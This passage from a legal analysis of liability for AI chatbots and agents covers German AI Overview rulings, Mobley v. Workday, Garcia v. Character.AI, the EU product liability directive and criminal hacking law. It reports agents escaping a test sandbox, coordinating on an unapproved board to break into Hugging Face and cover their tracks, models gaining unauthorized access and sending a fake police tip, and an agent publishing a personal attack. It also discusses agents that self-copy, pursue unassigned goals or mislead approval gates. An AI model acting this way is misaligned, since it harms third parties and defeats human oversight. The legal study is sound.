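Unlike a clinic's chatbot, which describes the clinic itself, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with search results, describe other people and businesses. German courts have long given search engines extra protection. A court can order anyone who directly violates another's rights to stop, even if they were not at fault. But a search engine that merely lists other people's pages counts as an indirect contributor and has to act only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation.

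In a judgment dated May 28, 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, refused to extend that protection to AI Overviews. The case concerned two related publishing companies. When someone searched for one company's name with the German word for "scam," the Overview began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and other dubious practices. It had mixed the publishers up with unrelated companies. No linked page connected the publishers to those companies, and the source listed first did not mention the publishers.

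Google argued that it was automatically displaying other people's information, and that users know AI can be wrong and can check the links. The court answered that the Overview used its own words and structure and contained claims found in none of its sources. Google was responsible for the result because it had introduced the AI and only it could influence the algorithms. People are not normally excused for a statement because others could disprove it through further research. The judges also noted that Overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every one.

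PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* treats another reason as the most consequential. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, because those sites had never made the false claims. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, nobody would be liable for a false statement that takes some work to disprove. Bans on the autonomy defense respond to a similar worry, that a victim may have no one to sue.

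The court issued a preliminary injunction with fines of up to €250,000 per violation and made Google pay 80% of the court costs. Two of the publishers' complaints failed, including one about a statement that appeared in neither Overview. The decision is weak precedent because it is a trial court's preliminary ruling. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was set to appeal.

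Another German court disagreed within days. LG Berlin II's *Urteil vom 01.06.2026* (2026) dismissed a perfume company's trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI-generated content about imitation scents. According to the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the Berlin judges thought users understand such text as a summary of other websites and that the operator only supplies the technical framework. The firm thinks this view is closer to how AI search works and fears that the Munich approach would encourage overly restrictive moderation.

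Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on liability and cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Munich, but not Berlin. The trend looks solid when a company's chatbot describes the company's own business, but unsettled when its AI summarizes what others have written. Different legal claims may explain part of the disagreement, but the Munich and Berlin courts also disagree about what an ordinary user takes an AI summary to be.

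### Workday: the vendor as agent

In the main American case, the alleged agent is Workday, a software company. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's screening platform. Every employer rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

He could do this because Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination by race, sex and similar traits, defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. The laws against age and disability discrimination contain similar wording. If employers delegated part of their hiring to Workday, Workday could be liable in its own right. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an "employment agency" but let the agent theory proceed, according to Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024). She also dismissed the claims of intentional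 discrimination but allowed those of disparate impact, which means that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, regardless of intent.

Judge Lin relied on the allegation that Workday's software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. A spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent just because an employer used the spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty. The judge saw no distinction in the discrimination statutes between delegating work to an automated agent and delegating it to a human one.

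Under this ruling, Workday is the agent and the algorithm is its tool, despite the title of Chang's essay, so the ruling fits the Restatement. The ruling also reverses the usual role of autonomy, because the more the software decides by itself, the stronger the case against the vendor. A vendor in Workday's position therefore benefits from showing that its software only applies the customer's criteria.

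The argument is weakest on control, because an agent must be subject to the principal's control, yet employers cannot inspect Workday's scoring rules. Chang answers that employers keep the right to control because they can switch features off, audit results, overrule individual rejections or end the contract. That standard is easy to meet, since customers can do most of those things with almost any supplier. Chang's argument seems to depend more on employers delegating the decision than on their controlling how it is made. California also relied on delegation in October 2025, when its employment regulations defined an agent as someone who exercises "a function traditionally exercised by the employer," including through an automated system.

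Chang would also treat a vendor that only makes recommendations as an agent if recruiters almost never reject its recommendations. A developer that publishes a model for employers to run themselves would not be an agent, because no employer has delegated anything to it. The same test explains why an American case about AI statements had the opposite result. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit over ChatGPT's output. A journalist had chosen the prompt and recognized the answer as false within about ninety minutes, so in Chang's view the journalist was still making the decisions.

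The court in *Mobley* has not found discrimination or awarded damages. In May 2025 Judge Lin let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants can join. Workday had disclosed that its platform processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In January 2026, HR Dive reports, Workday argued that the age law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact. The court disagreed, and in March Workday asked for permission to appeal that point early. Mobley filed a third amended complaint the same month, and the court had not yet decided in the spring whether to certify a class for the other claims, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. A trial judge's ruling on whether a complaint may proceed does not bind other courts, though they may find it persuasive.

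### When an employee analogy helps the employer

If software is a tool, a company cannot say that the software exceeded its authority. Some writers would nevertheless prefer to treat AI agents like human agents. In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that a company that would be liable for a human writer's errors should also be liable for an AI's. Otherwise, he argues, the law would reward companies that replace people with software by relieving them of liability.

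The incentive argument is sound, but treating AI agents fully like employees would also give companies the defenses that employers have. Under the Restatement, an employee acts outside the scope of employment when the act is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Suppose the accounting firm's agent stops tidying files and uses the client's bank details to buy computing time for a project of its own. The firm would make the autonomy defense in terms of agency law, comparing the agent to an employee who steals from a client and arguing that it was no longer working for the firm.

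This version works worst in the cases that matter most for safety. An agent that deletes the wrong invoices while tidying is clearly still doing its assigned work, but an agent that pursues a goal nobody gave it best fits the exception, and that is the failure alignment researchers worry about. A court would have to decide what the agent "intended," and each side would hire experts to describe the goals of a neural network. As discussed in the previous section, it is unclear whether AB 316 would rule this argument out.

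The exception is also less justified when the worker is an AI. A human employee who steals is personally liable and can go to prison, and knows it, so the law can still deter the employee even if it releases the employer. With an AI, releasing the accounting firm leaves only the developer to hold liable, and only if the client can prove a case against it.

Treating the agent as a tool avoids the problem, because a tool can't act outside the scope of employment. But the owner of a malfunctioning tool is ordinarily liable for an accident only if the owner was careless or strict liability applies, whereas an employer is liable for an employee's carelessness even if its own hiring and supervision were faultless. So the client of the careful accounting firm does better if the agent is treated as an employee, while the client whose bank details the agent misused may do better if it is treated as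 a tool.

The choice matters less for contracts and company statements, because the tool rule already attributes the output to the company, however careful the company was. That may be why the chatbot rulings look so simple. Neither *Moffatt* nor the Hamm case required a decision about who was at fault for a physical accident.

### Phantom agents and algorithmic corporations

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) look for a way to apply ideas from agency law to AI without pretending that it is a legal person. They call AI a "phantom" because it acts like an agent in practice but cannot bear responsibility in law. They separate three matters that debates about AI personhood tend to mix up, as Lee and colleagues explain. Status is whether something is a legal person. Attribution is how the law assigns intent and responsibility, and it does not require status. Governance consists of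 liability, regulation and insurance.

Their practical proposal is a list of five factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for the purposes of a particular legal rule:

- autonomy and initiative, meaning the gap between what a person directed and what the system did;
- goal persistence, or whether it kept pushing toward an objective despite obstacles;
- inducement of reliance, or whether its designers built it to win trust or emotional attachment;
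- opacity, or whether anyone can explain or reconstruct its behavior;
- deployment context, such as a high-risk setting or vulnerable users.

In the case of Heyneman's agent, the gap between asking for a speaking slot and buying a sponsorship would weigh toward treating the purchase as intentional. The independence that companies cite as an excuse in the autonomy defense becomes a reason to attribute intent. Companies also gain a reason to keep logs, because a system scores worse on opacity if nobody can reconstruct its steps.

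Lee and colleagues caution that the factors are not a recognized legal test. The factors are also unweighted, so they give a court little help with an agent that is highly autonomous but fully logged. And they address whether conduct counts as intentional more than who should answer for it when a developer, an integrator and a deployer all contributed. The deeper objection is that it may be unfair to impute fraud to a company where no human intended to deceive anyone. Courts usually base a corporation's intent on the intent of a human who works there, and fraud carries a stigma that negligence does not.

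*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) takes the more radical position that holding people liable will not be enough. In its hypothetical example, set in 2030, a homeowner lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which work with agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one authorized using the contractor's connection.

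The paper distinguishes two problems. "Thin" identity means tying each AI action to a human who might be responsible. "Thick" identity means telling the AI agents themselves apart, so that a penalty reaches the one that misbehaved. Arbel and colleagues think the law needs thick identity because capable agents will sometimes use harmful means without telling any human. Holding the owner liable does little if the owner could not have known what the agent was doing. A sanction that sets back the agent's own goal might still deter it, whether or not the agent is conscious.

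One proposal is an "algorithmic corporation," or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name, and would act only through a secure digital certificate traceable to its owners. AIs need money and computing power for almost any goal, so the AIs running an A-corp would have reason to avoid having to pay damages and to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps that made bad choices would run out of resources and disappear.

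This depends on the AIs valuing the A-corp's resources more than whatever they would gain from a wrongful act. An agent that expects to be beyond the reach of courts soon would not be deterred, a possibility the paper discusses as a "treacherous turn." Gervais and Nay conclude that attribution achieves the practical aims of personhood proposals without the implications of personhood. An article abstract posted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) objects that for two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to modern corporations, have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An A-corp run by AIs has no such people in charge.

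The proposal would also make the boldest autonomy defense partly true, because an A-corp, unlike Air Canada's chatbot, would be a separate legal entity. Its human owners could be held responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Otherwise the A-corp alone would presumably pay, and an owner could put very little money into it.

### Precautions that would have changed these cases

Companies that want to avoid Air Canada's liability need limits on what their AI can actually say or do. A private policy that the chatbot must not promise discounts does not bind a customer who never saw it, just as Heyneman's private spending limit would not bind the organizers. A chatbot that answers refund questions only by displaying the actual policy would have prevented Moffatt's claim. For an agent that spends money, the equivalent is a payment system that blocks any payment above a set amount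 until a person approves it.

UETA gives companies a reason to add one safeguard, a confirmation screen. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's electronic agent, such as ordering a hundred tickets instead of ten, can sometimes cancel the transaction if the system offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. The rule doesn't cover the software's mistakes, so it gives companies no reason to check their own agents.

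General warnings that AI makes mistakes seem to offer less protection. The Hamm court rejected the claim that customers know to check a chatbot's answers, and remarked that the clinic would hardly have installed one if they did. The Munich judges, however, noted that the Overview text contained no hint of unreliability, so a prominent warning might help a company in another case.

The Munich case also gives companies a reason to handle complaints well. The publishers' lawyers emailed Google on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so the publishers resubmitted theirs through an online form. A similar Overview was still appearing on February 10, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. The court thought Google could have compared the Overview with its sources without contacting anyone. Grünecker therefore recommends tracing outputs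 to their sources and having a procedure for investigating complaints.

*Mobley* favors human review of hiring software, but only if reviewers sometimes disagree with the software. If other courts looked only at whether a human formally made the final decision, vendors could satisfy them just by adding a recruiter who clicks "approve".

The money at stake gives companies a more mixed incentive. Air Canada owed a few hundred dollars, and the clinic owed €260 plus the costs of the lawsuit. In the German cases, the large fines apply only if the company violates the order afterwards. A first false statement therefore costs much less than a repeated one, which rewards quick correction more than testing before launch. That incentive can change at scale. Schneier cites tests that found errors in about 10% of AI Overviews, which he calculates is some 16,000 faulty summaries every second. Most are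 harmless, but Google could not correct them one complaint at a time.

Correcting an AI's error quickly can also count against a company in court. The Hamm court treated the clinic's repair as evidence that the clinic had controlled the chatbot all along and could easily have prevented the error. Leaving the chatbot alone would have been worse, since each new false answer could have brought another claim. American federal courts generally exclude evidence of later repairs when it is offered to prove negligence or a defect, but they can admit it to prove control if the defendant denies having control. A company that claims its AI was beyond its control therefore risks letting the jury hear how quickly it fixed the problem.

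## Product liability: treating an AI's autonomous behavior as a defect

In agency law, courts decide whose act the deletion was, and in negligence law, they decide who was careless. In product liability law, they decide whether the product was safe enough, so the autonomy defense is mostly irrelevant. A company whose toaster catches fire gains nothing by proving that nobody intended the fire. With an AI agent, the defense can even help the plaintiff, because "it deletes files on its own initiative" is a fair description of a defect.

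A product claim also has a different defendant. The accounting firm used the agent but didn't sell it, so the client would sue the developer. The client didn't buy the agent, but American courts generally let injured bystanders sue.

### Tests for a defective design or warning

American courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of product law, makes the risk-utility test more specific by requiring the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. California accepts both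 tests, but in its version of the risk-utility test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

The consumer expectations test works well for the deleted invoices, because someone who asks for a tidy folder expects the invoices to still be there. It works less well for unfamiliar behavior, because most people have no settled expectations about, for example, how an agent should handle a server password it finds.

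Under the risk-utility test, the client would propose a better design, such as an agent that asks for confirmation before deleting anything or moves deleted files to a trash folder for thirty days. The trash folder seems the stronger proposal because it uses little storage, it works even if the employee clicks "yes" without reading, and ordinary computers have had one for decades. Frankfurt Kurnit expects plaintiffs to make similar arguments, for example that an agent was defective because it did not require human approval for high-stakes actions.

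The client has to prove only that a feasible design would have prevented the loss, and doesn't have to explain why the model deleted the invoices. This is the main advantage of a product claim when nobody can trace the model's behavior to a human decision. Courts weigh costs and benefits much as they do in negligence, but they judge the design rather than the developer's conduct, so a developer that tested for a year and still left out the trash folder could lose.

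A product can also be defective because the company failed to warn about a foreseeable risk. The developer could have warned customers that the agent sometimes deletes files it classifies as redundant. The client would then have to show that a warning would have made a difference, for instance by leading the firm to switch deletion off. That is hard to show if the firm's staff don't read manuals. If a warning were enough, developers would have little reason to build the trash folder, because warnings cost much less than redesigns. The Restatement, however, does not accept a warning as a substitute for a reasonably safe design.

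### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The leading American ruling on generative AI as a defective product concerns Character.AI, a chatbot app on which users talk to invented characters. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) came before any evidence was presented, so the facts in it are the plaintiff's allegations, which the judge had to take as true.

Sewell Setzer III downloaded the app in April 2023, when he was 14, and mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Within months he had withdrawn from his family and quit his basketball team, and he wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later, exchanged a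 few last messages with the character, and died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's model and rehired the founders.

The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, so product liability law did not apply. Courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products, and they disagree about online platforms. One California court had found Facebook closer to a service, while a federal court in the same state had let product claims proceed over particular features of social media apps. The Florida judge similarly separated Garcia's complaints about content, which were the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide, from her complaints about design. The design complaints covered the missing age checks, the lack of a way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and the characters' human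 mannerisms, such as stuttering and appearing to type. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from its design.

The judge still had to explain how design choices could have caused the harm, when the boy had been reading words. She answered that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects." This is a generous approach to causation, because almost any harmful output is possible only because of some design choice. If other courts adopt it, plaintiffs can restate most complaints about content as complaints about design. An agent's deletion of a file raises less difficulty, because it isn't an idea or an expression.

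The judge also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because the defendants had released an app with risks they knew about and could control. The claims for product liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment survived, and the judge dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The defendants had objected to the failure-to-warn claim because Garcia had not shown that she usually read warnings. Under Florida law, a plaintiff who ignored a warning label loses at trial, but the judge knew of no rule requiring a plaintiff to plead that she had obeyed warnings in the past.

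The defendants' other main argument was free speech, and here the AI's independence counted against them. The judge relied on an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company that hands a decision to an AI has made any expressive choice of its own. The judge thought Character.AI's output looked more like the result of such a handoff, and was "not prepared to hold" at this stage that it was speech. A developer that wants constitutional protection for its model's output therefore has reason to stress human control over it, which makes it harder to argue that the model acted alone.

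No court decided whether the app was defective, whether it caused the death, or whether its output is protected speech. According to ABC17 News, a filing on January 7, 2026 showed that Garcia had settled with all the defendants, who also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) described the agreements as "in principle," and JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen it. The terms were not immediately available. Without them, other developers can see that such a claim can survive a motion to dismiss, but they can't tell how much it costs to settle.

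Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes *Garcia* as extending the social media rulings to standalone AI systems. That description fits the court's reasoning, but the ruling, like the one in *Mobley*, binds no other court. Plaintiffs are making similar arguments in the suits against OpenAI now consolidated in California. Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT is addictive and unreliable and lacks meaningful safeguards, especially for children. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that plaintiffs frame their claims this way partly to avoid Section 230 immunity. These cases are about conversations, so they will not directly settle how the tests apply to an agent that deletes files or spends money.

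### The EU directive

European law settles by statute several questions that American judges are answering case by case. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, a date the EU corrected in May from December 9.

The directive defines software as a product. According to the recitals in the text prepared for signature, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), this includes software that customers use through the cloud or by subscription, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The recitals explain the rules but don't bind courts in the same way. Information is still not a product, so a European court hearing a case like *Garcia*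 might also have to separate design from content.

Suppose the accounting firm's agent is also sold to households, and it deletes ten years of family photos from someone's computer. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, the owner doesn't have to show that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and listing possible side effects doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe. Courts must also consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release. The directive's recitals add that if a company builds a product that can start behaving in unexpected ways, it still has to answer for the harm this causes. This comes close to banning the autonomy defense in Europe, and it goes further than California's AB 316 because it is part of a system that makes the company liable without fault.

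A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. The directive removes this defense where the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control, and control lasts as long as the manufacturer is able to supply updates. For an agent that runs on the developer's own servers, that is probably as long as the agent exists. If the agent starts deleting photos six months after launch, the developer is in the same position as if the agent had done so on the first day. The directive therefore gives companies a stronger reason to keep monitoring a released agent than American design-defect law does, since that law usually judges a product as of the time of sale. An update, or an AI's own continuous learning, can also change a product so much that the law treats it as newly marketed, so an agent first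 sold in 2025 might come under the new rules.

The owner of the photos can't see the developer's test results, but once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. Under the recitals, this includes documents the company must create by compiling information it already has. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns clients that communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged in many member states, so a company might have to disclose an internal legal memo about a failed safety test.

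**Presumptions.** The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court must presume the product defective if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use, like a glass bottle that explodes.

If a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes causation. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Under the recitals, claimants don't have to explain how an AI system works internally.

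The company may rebut any of these presumptions. In the photo case, it would probably argue that the agent did not malfunction, because the owner had given the agent permission to delete files. The owner would answer that nobody expects "tidy up" to mean "destroy." The owner's argument seems stronger, and making it doesn't require hiring a machine learning expert.

Under the directive, a manufacturer also cannot reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party contributed to the damage, whereas AB 316 lets a developer reduce its share by pointing to another company's fault. Only the fault of the victim, or of someone the victim is responsible for, can reduce the payment. The manufacturer may try to recover some of the money from other liable companies afterwards.

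All of this depends on each country writing the directive into its own law, which is due by December 9, 2026. In a count from late summer, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. If a country misses the deadline, victims there may have to rely for a while on older national rules, which don't clearly cover software.

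The European Commission had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on carelessness. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI and let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). In a parliamentary debate in October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, while the center-right said the AI Act, the EU's main AI regulation, was enough. But the AI Act does little to replace the withdrawn directive, because it mostly sets requirements for companies to meet in advance and doesn't give an injured person a claim for damages.

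### Lost money, modified agents and harm nobody could design away

The gap is large for AI agents because product law covers so few financial losses. The directive compensates people for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. It excludes purely economic losses and data that people use for professional purposes, even if they also use it privately. The owner of the family photos has a claim, at least for the cost of recovering them. The accounting firm's client has none because the invoices are business records, and Heyneman would have none for his sponsorship bill.

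In a similar example from ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any resulting losses. The directive forbids contract terms that limit a manufacturer's liability to victims, but only for the kinds of damage it covers, which do not include these customers' financial losses.

Similarly, American product law generally leaves purely financial losses to contract law. Frankfurt Kurnit points out that AI vendors can use their contracts to disclaim liability, cap damages and require the customer to supervise the agent. Office agents mostly handle money, messages and business records, so their developers face much less risk from product liability than the makers of companion chatbots or self-driving cars.

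Under the directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer. So does a company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand. If the accounting firm retrains the agent on its own files and offers it to clients as a bookkeeping assistant, the firm may be liable without fault unless it proves that the damage came from a part its changes did not affect. That would be very hard to prove for a neural network, because retraining can change behavior unrelated to the new data.

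Unless specific safety rules set a different threshold, a change is substantial only if the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee it. This gives developers an incentive to assess risks less thoroughly. A developer that documents how customers might adapt its agent may remain the only party treated as the manufacturer when they make those changes, whereas a developer with a thin risk assessment can more easily share liability with its customer. Courts could limit this incentive by treating a thin assessment as evidence of a defect.

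Harm during testing may fall outside the directive. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and a company whose unreleased model escapes from a test could plausibly claim this exemption. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm before commercial deployment. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, wants a new liability law to cover testing and development.

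Finally, there is harm that no known design would have prevented. The directive gives manufacturers a "development risk" defense if they can prove that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Countries may drop this defense, within limits. Covington (2025), last updated in August 2026, lists nine countries that have chosen to keep it, including Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands, some with exceptions for particular sectors. Finland's draft law leaves it out.

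This defense is the nearest European equivalent of "nobody could have known it would do that." It protects a company from liability only for defects that nobody could have discovered, so a known defect does not qualify even if nobody can fix it. AI developers know, and often publish, that their models sometimes ignore instructions or take actions nobody asked for. A developer would therefore have to persuade a court that the relevant defect was much more specific than this general tendency.

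The defense also depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a developer can't qualify for it by declining to run an obvious test. That partly answers the worry that liability discourages companies from investigating their own systems, but a developer that skips the test still has fewer embarrassing documents to disclose.

American law is more lenient than European law toward a developer with a known problem that it can't fix. Suppose an agent ignores an instruction once in ten thousand tasks and no developer knows how to train this behavior out. The plaintiff can't point to a better model, but can still propose safeguards around it, such as fewer permissions or a trash folder for deleted files. If no feasible safeguard would have prevented the harm, for example because the agent gave its user a false reason to approve the action, there is no reasonable alternative design. The plaintiff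 then probably loses in courts that require one, unless the product was so dangerous and of so little use that the company should not have sold it. In Europe the same plaintiff might win, because people can be entitled to expect more safety than the industry knows how to provide.

### The Reasonable Agent Standard

Both legal systems leave courts to decide what a safe agent looks like. Yao proposes an answer, the Reasonable Agent Standard, which would require developers to build in four features:

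- confirmation gates, so that the agent describes any irreversible, financially significant or legally consequential action, or one that affects third parties, and waits for approval;
- information about uncertainty and sources whenever someone might rely on the agent's advice;
- "runtime grounding," meaning periodic checks that the agent is still pursuing what the user asked for;
- tamper-evident logs of prompts, actions, permissions and approvals.

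The standard would apply mainly through negligence, but Yao would also treat some omissions as design defects. The standard is appealing partly because a court could check for these features in the code, interface and logs without judging whether a model's output was reasonable. Some coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, already have part of what it requires, since they can ask for approval before certain operations, such as network access. Yao objects that technical risks trigger these requests but legal risks, such as signing a sponsorship or publishing an accusation, may not.

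The standard would have helped Heyneman, who would surely have refused the sponsorship if the agent had asked. It is less certain that it would have saved the deleted invoices, because the employee might have approved the deletion without reading the prompt. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to confirmation gates and that nobody has yet tested the standard empirically. This is a serious weakness, because checking whether a gate works is much harder than checking whether it exists. A user who approves an action also takes on some of the blame, so developers could add prompts that do little for safety but move liability to customers. A court that only checked whether a gate existed would reward them for doing so.

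Another problem is that the first requirement, as worded, relies on the agent to describe the planned act. An agent that has misunderstood its task will describe the act wrongly, and one pursuing its own goal has a reason to misdescribe it. A safer version would put the gate in ordinary software outside the model, which would block the deletion command and show the user the exact list of files.

A case Yao discusses shows how hard it is to decide where the gates should go. In February 2026, a software project's volunteer maintainer reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly let it write code, respond to comments and blog with little supervision, and did not read the post before it was published. Yao argues that an informed choice to run an agent autonomously can increase the operator's share of the fault,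 but does not excuse a design that lets the agent publish damaging factual claims without review. A gate that catches only those claims would have to distinguish defamatory posts from ordinary ones. A gate on every post would be more reliable, but few people would want a blogging agent that needs approval for each post. An operator who runs the agent on their own computer may also be able to remove the gate.

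Runtime grounding is the least convincing requirement. Yao applies it to a case modeled on *Garcia*, in which a companion chatbot drifts toward encouraging self-harm. The developer would be strictly liable for not making the chatbot check its behavior against the user's goals. But a lonely teenager's expressed goal may be to keep the conversation going. The precautions Garcia said were missing, such as age checks and a way to exclude indecent content, protect users from some of the things they ask for.

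Logging seems the most useful of the four because it doesn't depend on the user's attention or the model's honesty. But the company most likely to be sued also controls the records. Yao would let courts count missing or selective logs against that company, and the EU directive does something similar by presuming a defect when a product lacks logging that another law requires. The AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, but Stanciuc reports that the EU has delayed a core part of that law. Developers have reason to record as little as possible until a missing log costs them more than a damaging one would.

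## Laws that require intent: AI agents that hack and the bills to close the gap

A developer's intent often decides a criminal case, though it hardly matters in product liability. Criminal law is therefore where the autonomy defense still has its best chance of succeeding, in the form described earlier as "no human intent." If an AI agent breaks into another company's servers without anyone telling it to, its developer can truthfully deny having intended the break-in, and that may be a sufficient defense under the main American hacking law. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had carried out an attack of this kind.

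### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a widely used platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that a swarm of AI agents had hacked into part of its infrastructure. Five days later, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack through an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them had carried it out.

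Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, after four and a half days and more than 17,600 automated attacks, according to Rutherford (2026). Rep. Ted Lieu's office says the agents also got into at least four other online services and targeted a customer of another AI company. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese article compiled from foreign press reports, adds that they tried to steal data and cover their tracks.

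*AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm memo by Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), summarizes OpenAI's disclosure as a breakout "with no direct human instruction." That describes the cause of the attack and doesn't by itself deny responsibility for it. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, nevertheless takes it as a denial. At a hearing on September 30, he said that AI executives admit their product is out of control and then immediately add, "But we're not responsible for it" (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). He was caricaturing the industry, not quoting anyone at OpenAI.

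Around the beginning of August, Anthropic similarly disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to the live systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. In October it disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). In each case the company that built the models was also running them, so it had no customer to share the blame with. That makes these incidents simpler than most disputes about AI agents are likely to be.

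The first response in Congress was the AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow down dangerous models. The maximum penalty would be $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. A news report posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office describes the trigger as a "loss-of-control scenario," in which a model does something risky that its developer did not intend. A developer's lack of intent, which may protect it under hacking law, would therefore be the government's reason to intervene under this bill, although a shutdown order wouldn't compensate anyone.

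### Who "intentionally" broke in?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in the 1980s, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and, for example, take information or cause damage. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) has no doubt that a human who knowingly exploited a security flaw to enter another organization's systems would be committing a crime. It finds the question "more complex" when an agent does the same, because the agent may have no malicious aim and may simply be pursuing its assigned goal by methods nobody authorized.

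The difficulty is finding a person who had the required intent. OpenAI's agents are not legal persons, and its employees apparently meant to run a test inside a closed environment. The employees deliberately started the agents, but that is not the same as deliberately entering Hugging Face's servers.

In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-spreading program that multiplied much faster than he had expected and disabled computers across the United States. Morris argued that he had not intended the damage, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the law at the time required only that he intended the unauthorized access. Losing control of the program was no excuse, since he had designed it to get into other people's computers. OpenAI, by contrast, can say it designed its test to keep the agents out of other people's computers.

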